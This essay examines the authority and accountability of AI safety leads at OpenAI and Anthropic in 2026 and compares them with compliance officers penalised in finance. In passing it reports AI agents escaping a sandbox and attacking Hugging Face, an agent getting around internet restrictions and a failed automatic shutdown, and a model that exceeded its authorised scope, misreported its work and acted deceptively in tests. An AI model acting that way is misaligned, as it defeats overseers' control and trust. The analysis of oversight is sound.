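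The Preparedness team, which assesses whether models pose catastrophic risks, is the disputed case. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI was streamlining ahead of a share sale, after Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests".

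An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when the denial appeared.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since both describe senior people in charge of separate subjects. They differ on whether those people still make up a team. The difference matters if each specialist finds a model tolerable but the findings are worrying as a whole, because somebody has to put them together and object. In OpenAI's account, that person is Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, moved after about five months to work on the implications of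 self-improving AI.

Chen argued for the July merger on the grounds that safety work needs "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a good argument, because a researcher who raises a problem while her colleagues are still planning a training run may be asking them for a few days' work, but if she raises it the week before launch, she is asking the company to postpone the launch. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where warnings written by people too far from the models "go to be filed".

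Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. If Jain objects to a launch, the objection goes first to Glaese, an executive who is also responsible for research. She could settle it in good faith before Altman or the board hears of it, and her view of what is reasonable will reflect both parts of her job. Banks and insurers that keep control functions separate from the business do so because of a similar risk.

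Integration probably helps with most safety problems, since most have a fix that the research team would accept once it understood the problem. Independence matters for the occasional problem with no quick fix, when the safety lead's only useful advice is to wait. A company could get much of the benefit of both by placing safety researchers in the model teams while giving the safety lead her own line to the board. OpenAI's published explanation of the merger gives reasons for working closely with researchers, which a safety lead can do without reporting to one of them.

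### The effect of dismissals on those who stay

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns.

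OpenAI's research leaders denied this in a statement printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders cannot settle this, and most of OpenAI's employees probably can't either. A researcher deciding whether to object has to guess, and if she believes objecting is dangerous, she will be just as likely to stay quiet whether or not she is right. A safety lead depends on such researchers for evidence, but she may also have to remove them. Korbak says he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him.

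### Models that companies did hold back

Other AI companies besides Anthropic have slowed down by choice. Like Anthropic's delayed training run, these cases are evidence of a safety lead's power only if the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

Among the recent cases, Meta's provides the weakest evidence. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months "to focus on safety and security". Muse is the company's personal AI agent (Infobae, *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo*, 2026). His post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) printed in full, credits the decision to "we" and mentions no safety lead. He was arguing that each company can set a safe pace for itself, so he had a reason to present the delay as routine. Since he controls most of Meta's shareholder votes,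 it is hard to see how any employee could have imposed the delay on him.

OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 is better documented. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used the pause to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. It held back one large run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. When it moved the paused work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

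Altman presented the pause as the company's own choice. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The Next Web noted in mid-August that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra. The pause is evidence that Altman agreed, but it doesn't show whether a safety lead persuaded him or he reached the same conclusion from the news about Hugging Face.

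Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios he thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that it would have lost even more researchers without a pause. If he is right, staff also influenced the decision, and they had some real authority because they would have been hard to replace. That power belongs to a group and works best when the whole group is alarmed, so a safety lead who is alone in her worry can't draw on it.

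OpenAI paused again in September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it stopped training some capable models while it strengthened safeguards, after an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions. The report does not name who made the decision. The safety staff did not have to persuade anyone that an agent might break through a control, because one already had. A safety lead's hardest cases are forecasts of problems that have not happened yet.

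The best evidence for a safety lead's influence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. The company dropped the launch after researchers flagged the model's behaviour in testing. Jain, by then described as head of safety systems, explained the reasons publicly. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The model also behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, and Jain acknowledged the trade-off.

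Here the safety team's findings evidently mattered, and no accident had forced the company to act. But Jain explained the decision without claiming to have made it, and Altman had joined a public call for slower development earlier that month. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. In the terms of the economists' model, α was high. A model that pleased every customer and also helped a few of them make a pathogen would be a much harder test of a safety lead's authority.

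One of OpenAI's newer procedures could help her in such a case, at least before a model is released. The safety page for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". If "blocking" means what it appears to, staff can't start using a model until it has passed, so a delay in testing delays the model's use instead of weakening the case against it. A chief executive who wanted to go ahead would have to waive the test or lower its passing score, and either would be harder to do quietly than ignoring advice.

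## Who left, and who answered for failures, at AI companies

OpenAI has had three heads of preparedness since December 2023, and none of them lasted a year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from April 2025, describes the first two. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, held the post until July 2024, when the company moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him and stepped down quietly in March 2025. Dylan Scandinaro held the post for about five months from February 2026, according to The Next Web.

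### How long safety leads stay

If Mądry started when OpenAI founded the team in December 2023, the three men served about seven, eight and five months. Someone held the post for about 20 of the 31 months to July 2026.

OpenAI kept assessing models during the long gap. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had spread the work across several teams and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was deciding which protections a model needed, and the position was to rotate every year. But OpenAI's framework did not name the group's members, so an outsider would have struggled to find out who was responsible. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to find out what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept its word, and who was responsible.

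Short tenures make it harder to hold the right person accountable. A head of preparedness who leaves after seven months has probably worked under a framework that someone else wrote, and a model she assessed may cause harm after her successor has taken over. Investigators who ask to speak to the head of preparedness could easily get someone who never saw the assessment.

The head of safety systems, who runs a broader group of teams, seems to last longer, though one tenure is too few to show what is typical. Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024 and left in July 2026. The Next Web says he held the post for two years, but it would be closer to 20 months if he took over only when Weng left the company in November 2024.

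### The reasons people gave

Most of the well-documented departures are from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* and Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) cover the group who left in the summer of 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* also mentions people leaving xAI, but there is too little information to compare xAI or Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic. Everyone below worked at OpenAI unless the table lists another company.

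| Left or moved | Person and post | Led a safety function? | Time in post | Reason reported, and any reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and co-lead of Superalignment | Yes | Under a year as co-lead | None about safety |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-lead of Superalignment | Yes | Under a year | Too little computing power; safety had come second to products. OpenAI defended its approach |
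| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, head of preparedness | Yes | About 7 months | None; OpenAI moved him |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | Yes | Unclear; over 6 years at OpenAI | Limits on what he could publish |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, head of safety systems | Yes | Unclear | None about safety |
| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, head of preparedness | Yes | About 8 months | Wanted to build things again. OpenAI said he was excited about other work |
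| Late 2025 | Andrea Vallone, head of safety research on mental health | Yes | Unclear | None; later joined Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | Yes | Unclear | Hard to let values govern actions; planned to study poetry |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, earlier head of Mission Alignment | Until February 2026 | 16 months, then 5 as futurist | Could work on safety from outside a leading lab |
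| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal, earlier chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Chair from about February 2025 | None |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Yes | 20 months to 2 years | None. OpenAI thanked him and said safety work should be closer to research |
| July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, head of preparedness | Yes | About 5 months | None; moved to study self-improving AI |
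| August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | Ethics | Under a year | None |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, researcher, Anthropic | No | 3 years at OpenAI and Anthropic | Both companies were racing recklessly. Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slowdown |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, safety transparency lead | Safety reports | 2 years on the safety systems team | Culture. OpenAI said it pauses or holds back models when necessary |

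Leaving out Coxon, who worked on training models, 14 of these people led some part of a company's safety or ethics work. Only Leike and Brundage gave reasons that amount to a lack of power or resources. Leike also objected to his company's priorities, as did Robinson and, more vaguely, Sharma. Quiñonero Candela and Achiam gave personal or career reasons. For the other eight, no reported reason bears on safety.

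The public statements only modestly support the idea that safety leads leave because they are powerless. A lead who left without comment may have had a grievance, but may also have been exhausted or had a better offer. Mądry's case could be read either way. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all", which makes his removal look bad. But OpenAI moved him to reasoning a few months before it launched its first reasoning models, and it may have wanted one of its best researchers on its most important project.

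The categories also overlap. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, finding problems and then fixing them, which he called a matter of culture. However, Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for change, and found it next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. His complaint about culture is therefore also a complaint about lack of power, even if he had plenty of influence over the wording of reports.

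### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes voice stronger. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the critics it most needs.

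A safety lead who can't hold or veto a launch can still resign, and no chief executive can override that decision. Her resignation hurts the company because it has to find a successor, reporters ask why she left, and her colleagues wonder what she knew. Threatening to resign may give her more influence than resigning, because she can make the threat before a launch and loses that leverage once she leaves.

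The best evidence that leaving can affect a company is the resignation of Coxon, who never led a safety team. On 9 September 2026 he announced that he had left Anthropic because he thought AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk over the following days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development that week. He may well have been planning to anyway, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, but Coxon probably made it harder for him to wait.

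Sharma's job was more relevant, but his resignation seems to have achieved less. In a public letter in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" but didn't say why he was leaving. He wrote that he had felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most and that he planned to become "invisible", according to Tech Brew (2026). Anthropic dropped its pause commitment later that month. Nothing in the letter shows that he objected to that change, so nobody could use his resignation as an argument against it.

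Confidentiality is probably the biggest obstacle for a safety lead who wants her resignation to have an effect, because she can usually publish her conclusion but not the test results behind it. Robinson's main examples, the Hugging Face attack and a later failure of internet controls, were already public, so readers had little new evidence for checking his judgment that OpenAI was careless.

Money also discourages people from speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, was ready to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped such terms in May 2024, after they became public. Even without such terms, a safety lead who leaves before their shares vest loses money, and an upcoming share sale gives them more reason to wait.

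A company can undo much of a resignation's remaining effect by quietly appointing a successor. OpenAI had somebody ready to take over from Mądry and from Heidecke, so neither departure left an obvious gap that the company had to explain. If the new person accepts conditions that the last one refused, the resignation has only disrupted the company for a few weeks. Competition for staff makes a resignation more damaging to the company, since a safety lead can take her skills to a rival. Vallone went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work. But OpenAI also filled its preparedness post with someone from Anthropic.

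Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics also seems to fit OpenAI in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 people remained of roughly 30 who had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and said they were "individually giving up". Fourteen people resigning together over a launch might stop it, but leaving separately over several months mostly makes it easier to win the next argument against those who stay.

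Each public resignation may also attract less attention than the last. Robinson admitted in his essay that leaving OpenAI and saying so had become "something of a cliché" (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). He had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his own.

### Turnover among other executives

Other senior people also leave OpenAI, which makes these departures weaker evidence of a problem with safety posts. *Business Insider*, cited by The Next Web, counted twelve executives who had left in 2026 by mid-August. Denise Dresser lasted eight months as chief revenue officer, about as long as a head of preparedness, but that doesn't show that OpenAI neglects revenue. Fidji Simo, the second most senior executive, stepped back because of illness, and Expansión reports that the head of marketing left to recover from cancer.

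Axios describes the summer's departures as a deliberate leadership change before a share sale, and one of its sources called them an overdue removal of underperformers. The source didn't single out the safety leads, and an anonymous source close to a company has reasons to criticize people who have left. Still, a reshuffle of the whole leadership explains some of the departures without any dispute over safety. Gizmodo jokes that OpenAI's safety chiefs are always leaving, but acknowledges there is no direct evidence that Heidecke left because the company wanted faster launches.

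A proper test would compare the yearly departure rate of safety leads with that of other executives at the same level. Even then, similar rates would not show that the two groups leave for similar reasons. A revenue chief can leave because sales were disappointing, while a safety lead may leave because she found a problem and nobody acted on it.

The people who explain why they left are not a random sample either. People who are alarmed, financially secure and comfortable with reporters are far more likely to publish an essay than people who left for a quieter job, so the published reasons look more dramatic than the typical one. There is also a bias in the other direction, because confidentiality terms and the hope of another job in a small industry keep some unhappy people quiet. The endorsements from Coxon's former colleagues are therefore useful, because they came from people who had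 not left and had something to lose by agreeing with him.

Some public resignations have little to do with catastrophic risk. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, left in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News, she feared the company would learn to exploit the many intimate conversations it had stored. Her complaint was serious, but it doesn't bear on whether a safety lead can stop a dangerous launch.

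### Who explained the incidents of 2026

The people who answered publicly for the year's worst incidents were mostly senior executives. Altman called the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's "most severe" incident to date, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Glaese and Pachocki explained the pauses that followed. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive who was its top lawyer during the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, appeared at the Australian hearing on the breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. US House Democrats addressed their questions about rogue agents to OpenAI and Anthropic as companies.

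These executives are roughly the right people to explain failures, since they control budgets, schedules and launches. But accountability also requires someone who can impose consequences. Politicians can embarrass an executive, but the power to dismiss Altman belongs to OpenAI's board.

OpenAI also did not name individuals in its own account of the causes, from November 2026. It wrote that the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means running models in isolated environments. It described new safeguards, including training its most capable models without live access to the internet. Engineers often prefer this kind of account because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. But it leaves out who decided that sandboxing was enough and whether anyone had objected.

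Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a *New York Times* report that employees had raised concerns with executives about security and monitoring before some of the agents escaped. If written copies of those warnings exist, they could clear a safety lead who passed them on and count against an executive who ignored them. They would also count against a safety lead who never passed them on.

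A safety lead could also be fairly held responsible for some failures. When an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions in September, the monitoring system was meant to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff (Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026)). Whoever built and tested the shutdown mechanism should have to explain why it failed, and that could easily be a safety team.

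### Whether anyone has blamed a safety lead

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly blamed a safety lead for any of these incidents. News of Heidecke's exit from OpenAI broke on 10 July. According to its incident report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. This order of events suggests that he did not leave because he was blamed for the attack, although the timing of the July departures at OpenAI could otherwise suggest blame.

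Scandinaro's case is less clear, because he moved at the end of July, shortly after that discovery. He stayed at OpenAI, in a job that The Next Web describes as narrower than his old one and, on most accounts, harder. That would be an odd punishment for someone OpenAI held responsible for a disaster. But a company that wanted to blame a safety lead quietly could transfer him without explanation, and that would look much the same to outsiders.

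OpenAI has visibly penalised only three safety staff since the attack: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, researchers it fired in October. None of them headed a safety function. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

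By both accounts, OpenAI did not fire the researchers for causing or failing to prevent an incident. OpenAI says it fired them for a breach of secrecy, which would be ordinary discipline. The researchers say the real reason was their warnings, which would mean OpenAI punished them for objecting, a different danger from scapegoating.

There is no well-documented case of a court or regulator penalising an AI company's safety lead over an incident. This is weak reassurance, because official inquiries into corporate failures often take years, and at the end of 2026 less than six months had passed since the Hugging Face attack.

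## How blame reached compliance and risk officers in finance

Banks and brokerage firms have employed named compliance and risk officers for decades, and regulators have fined or banned some of these officers after failures. Their cases are a better guide to what could happen to an AI safety lead than anything that has happened at an AI company.

Two American pharmaceutical executives told the criminologist John Braithwaite that they held the title of "vice-president responsible for going to jail", Lexchin reports. They regarded it as part of their job to serve the sentence if a criminal court convicted the company and imposed jail time. *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Braithwaite, 1984) drew on interviews with 131 executives in five countries, so two such titles hardly prove that the practice was common.

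A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, suggests that the job of going to jail once belonged to the chief legal officer and may have passed to the head of compliance. An executive who knowingly accepts that job presumably gets pay and rank in return, but a compliance officer or a safety lead can end up with it without anyone having planned it or told her.

### How blame settles on one officer

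Regulators often require a financial firm to name a compliance officer, although the duty to obey the law usually stays with the firm. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has sometimes treated the officer as the cause of the firm's breach.

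In 2015, for example, the SEC charged the compliance chief of the investment firm BlackRock. One of the firm's portfolio managers ran a fund with a large holding in his own family's business. The compliance chief knew this and oversaw an internal review, which concluded there was no conflict of interest. The SEC disagreed and found that the compliance chief had "caused" BlackRock's violation, even though the rules applied to the firm and did not single out its compliance officer.

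John Telfer, the anti-money-laundering officer at the broker Meyers Associates, had a weaker defence. The SEC held him "personally responsible" for suspicious transactions that the firm had failed to report, because of his role. But he had also ignored warning signs that another firm pointed out to him.

Investigators follow the documents, which tend to lead to the compliance officer. David Osunkwo was an outside consultant who served as compliance chief for two investment firms. He filed a form that overstated the assets they managed by nearly $120 million, having relied on an estimate from their chief investment officer. The SEC fined Osunkwo $30,000 and suspended him. He bore some blame because the form said that the investment officer had certified its contents, and Osunkwo hadn't checked that with him. But anyone tracing the error back would reach Osunkwo's filing before the estimate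 behind it.

A safety lead's signed assessment would be just as easy to find, whereas the chief executive's reasons for launching may exist only in the memories of those present. Hindsight also counts against the document. American investment advisers must have procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent violations, and the Bar Association points out that regulators will probably assess a procedure's reasonableness after a violation has happened.

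Higher up, responsibility is shared and harder to prove. Directors vote together based on summaries, and each can say she relied on the others or on management. If the compliance officer reports to someone below the chief executive, her warnings may reach the chief executive late and softened, and he can then truthfully deny having seen the originals. The law professor Buell describes a "responsibility gap" in one serious corporate case after another, a gap that the 2008 financial crisis made obvious.

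Braithwaite and Fisse (1985), in *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime*, used interviews at the head offices of Japanese companies to distinguish several ways companies respond to this gap. A senior figure may accept blame as a matter of honour, or the head of a unit may answer for everything that happens in it, like a ship's captain. A company may also nominate someone in advance to be held responsible, or try to work out who was actually at fault. Braithwaite and Fisse warn that any of these can be unjust and ineffective when the decision was more or less collective. A safety lead is closest to someone nominated in advance, and launch decisions are often collective.

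Power also affects who gets the blame. Warren Boeker's *Power and Managerial Dismissal* (1992) followed 67 semiconductor companies over 22 years and found that when results were poor, powerful chief executives tended to keep their jobs while the managers below them lost theirs. A board that is unwilling to dismiss its chief executive over poor sales may also be unwilling to do so over a breach of the law, although the two are not the same.

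Finally, the firm has a lot to gain from settling. *Compliance Officers* (Martin, 2015) explains how the American federal sentencing guidelines set a company's fine. Each company starts with a "culpability score" of five. Having an effective compliance programme at the time of the offence lowers the score by three points, and reporting the offence, cooperating with investigators and accepting responsibility can lower it by one to five more. The score determines the multiplier applied to the base fine, from 0.05 for a score of zero or below to 4 for a score of ten or above. A base fine of $10 million could therefore become as little as $500,000 or as much as $40 million.

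A company in that position wants to show that it had a good programme and that somebody failed to carry it out. That account reduces the company's fine and puts the blame on whoever ran the programme. The officer wants to show that the programme lacked money or that executives ignored it, which would undermine the company's claim that the programme was effective. Once the company settles, a court may never test her account.

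The guidelines can also help the compliance officer. To earn the credit, the company must have given the people who run the programme adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or its equivalent. A company that claims the credit can't easily say later that she was a minor figure whom nobody needed to listen to. But if the company has exaggerated her authority to the government, she will have trouble proving that she had none.

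### Three questions about each case

A penalty for a named officer is not enough to establish scapegoating, since some named officers do their jobs badly. Three questions help to separate the cases:

1. Was the person responsible on paper for the thing that failed?
2. Did the person lack the power to prevent the failure, or try to prevent it and get overruled?
3. Did people with more power over the failure escape a comparable penalty?

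If the answer to all three is yes, the officer was a scapegoat. If she had the power to act and didn't, she may have deserved her penalty, even if others did too. The third question follows a principle that Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, credits to his colleague Brent Fisse: everyone who should be accountable for a corporate crime should be held to account, including the company, the board, executives and outsiders who helped. Braithwaite adds that this should mostly happen without punishment. He thinks the usual mistake is to hold only one person accountable, and that fining that person more heavily does not correct it.

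The table applies the questions to well-known British and American cases. It includes a lender and a technology chief, who worked outside compliance and risk, because their cases are among the most instructive examples of one person taking the blame.

| Person and post | Penalty | Responsible on paper? | Powerless or overruled? | Did more powerful people escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at HBOS | Dismissed in 2004 | Yes, for oversight | Yes, by his account | Yes |
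| Peter Cummings, head of corporate lending at HBOS | £500,000 fine and a ban, September 2012 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steven Smith, money-laundering reporting officer at Sonali Bank UK | £17,900 fine and a ban from similar posts, October 2016 | Yes | Partly | No; the chief executive later received a £76,400 fine |
| Thomas Haider, compliance chief of MoneyGram | $1 million assessed in December 2014; settled in May 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year bar from compliance work at money transfer firms | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
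| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | £81,620 fine, April 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes, although the bank paid £48.65 million |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer for Wells Fargo's retail bank | $10 million and a ban, ordered in January 2025 | Yes | Partly | No |
| David Julian, chief auditor of Wells Fargo, and Paul McLinko, an audit director | $7 million and $1.5 million, ordered in January 2025 | Yes | No | No |

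None of these people clearly meets all three conditions for having been a scapegoat. Moore has three yeses, but nobody blamed him for the failure.

### HBOS

Lloyds and the taxpayer rescued HBOS, a large British bank, when it nearly collapsed in 2008. Its chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed Moore in 2004. Moore said he had warned that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. Crosby denied dismissing him because of the warnings, and KPMG, the accounting firm the bank hired to investigate, did not support Moore's claims. Moore made them public in 2009, and Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator.

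If Moore was right, HBOS punished him for objecting, as the three researchers fired by OpenAI say happened to them. He had a strong defense against blame for the bank's later failure, since he could show that he had left long before it. A risk officer who had stayed and kept quiet would have been far more exposed to blame.

People who say that one HBOS executive took the blame for everyone usually mean Cummings. The FSA fined him because his division lent aggressively to companies without controlling the risk. He fails the test on the second question, because he ran the division and nobody had to overrule him for the loans to go ahead, so it was reasonable to penalise him.

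It was much less reasonable to stop with Cummings. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards placed the main responsibility for HBOS's downfall on Crosby, his successor Andy Hornby and the chairman, Lord Stevenson. A later review by the barrister Andrew Green criticised the FSA for investigating only Cummings and found that it should have considered investigating Hornby as well. Regulators then looked at other former managers but fined none of them.

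The narrow result came from officials' early decision about whose conduct to examine. By the time Parliament objected, it was late to build a case against anyone else. A safety lead has a strong interest in that decision, because if investigators examine only the safety assessment, even a fair inquiry can produce findings only about her.

### Smith, Haider and Abarca

Sonali Bank UK was the small British arm of a bank owned by the government of Bangladesh. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had replaced the FSA as the conduct regulator, fined it about £3.25 million for poor defences against money laundering. Smith's case looks clearly unfair at first, because his department was short of staff, he had no control over the bank's budget, and his was the first individual penalty.

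But a money-laundering reporting officer can go to the board, and the FCA found that Smith had used that access to reassure the board that the controls were working, even though internal auditors had warned of weaknesses. It also found that he had not pressed hard enough for more resources. Most of the case against him rests on his failure to tell the board the truth about the controls, which he could have done even though he lacked the power to fix them himself. The chief executive's larger fine came later, so anyone judging the case in 2016 would have thought that the chief executive had escaped punishment.

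A safety lead could make the same mistake with good intentions. If she believes a gloomy report will only annoy the chief executive, she may describe an underfunded testing programme as adequate and hope to improve it quietly, but her report would then be the best evidence against her.

Haider's case caused more alarm among American compliance officers. MoneyGram, a global consumer money-transfer company, had let fraudsters use its network and had settled criminal charges with the Department of Justice. The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, then assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider personally. The Bar Association lists his case among several in which the compliance chief was the only officer held individually accountable, and notes that the law put the duty on the firm.

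However, he had more power than the word "compliance" suggests. In the settlement, he accepted responsibility for failing to cut off certain outlets after seeing strong signs that they were taking part in fraud. If he could have closed those outlets, he wasn't powerless. Executives outside compliance also profited from the outlets that stayed open, so it is fair to ask why nobody above him paid anything. But even if others should have been penalized too, it doesn't follow that he was the wrong person to penalize.

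Abarca comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their money. Sabis, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, built and ran the system. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, fined Abarca for not doing enough to make sure Sabis was ready.

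Abarca couldn't replace Sabis, because it belonged to the same group as TSB, and the board took part in the decision to go ahead. The chief executive, Paul Pester, left later in 2018 and received no fine. But Abarca was the senior manager responsible for Sabis, and he could have demanded better evidence before telling colleagues it was ready. The regulator penalised him for that assurance, which was his own work, not for the decision to switch systems.

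Even so, Abarca was the only person fined, and newspaper readers who remember the episode will probably remember him as the man punished for the TSB disaster.

### Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, pursued both the people who had pushed the targets and those who should have noticed the misconduct.

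The former chief executive, John Stumpf, agreed to pay $17.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, settled for $17 million and a ban, and separately pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The board also took back tens of millions of dollars in pay from each. The risk and audit officers in the table faced large penalties too, but the two executives with the most power over the sales targets fared worse, so the case fails the test on the third question.

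Russ Anderson was the risk officer inside the division that Tolstedt ran, so challenging the sales targets meant challenging her own boss. But the OCC also concluded that she had misled examiners, and her reporting line did not require that. Julian had far more independence because, as chief auditor, he could go to the directors without Tolstedt's consent. He therefore had the least excuse for silence of the officers discussed here, and the OCC blamed him for failing to find the problem and escalate it.

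The penalties are a poor measure of how much each person was to blame. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer for the whole bank, outranked Russ Anderson but settled early for $1.25 million. Russ Anderson contested the charges, and the OCC, which had originally sought $5 million from her, ordered her to pay $10 million. It ordered Julian to pay more than three times what it had first sought from him. The January 2025 orders could be challenged in court, so the final amounts may differ. An officer who thinks she is innocent has to consider whether trying to prove it is worth several years and the risk of a much larger penalty.

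This makes settled cases hard to interpret. A final notice contains the facts that the regulator chose to include and the officer agreed not to dispute. If an officer was overruled in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, the notice may record that she failed to act. Some cases that fail the second question, judged by the notice alone, might have passed if a court had heard all the witnesses.

### How often regulators charge compliance officers

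Famous cases are a poor guide to how likely an ordinary officer is to face a penalty. The best count is in Regulatory Notice 22-10, published in March 2022 by FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. From 2018 to 2021, FINRA brought nearly 440 cases over failures of supervision and charged a chief compliance officer in 28 of them, or about 6%. In 18 of those 28, according to FINRA's announcement, the officer was also the firm's chief executive or president.

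That leaves ten cases in four years, a little over 2%, in which FINRA charged someone who ran compliance but not the firm. In all ten, it found that the firm had given the officer specific supervisory duties and that the officer had failed to perform them reasonably. FINRA had about 3,400 member firms at the time. If each had one compliance chief, a chief's yearly chance of being charged was about one in 500, counting those who also ran their firms.

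The low figure is partly a result of how FINRA assigns responsibility. It starts from the position that the compliance chief only advises and that the firm's president is responsible for supervision unless he has reasonably delegated it. Before charging a compliance chief, FINRA considers whether the firm gave her too little staff or money, burdened her with competing duties, or defined her responsibilities poorly, and whether she raised such problems with the firm's leaders. It also considers whether it would be better to charge the president or a line manager. The second and third questions cover nearly the same factors.

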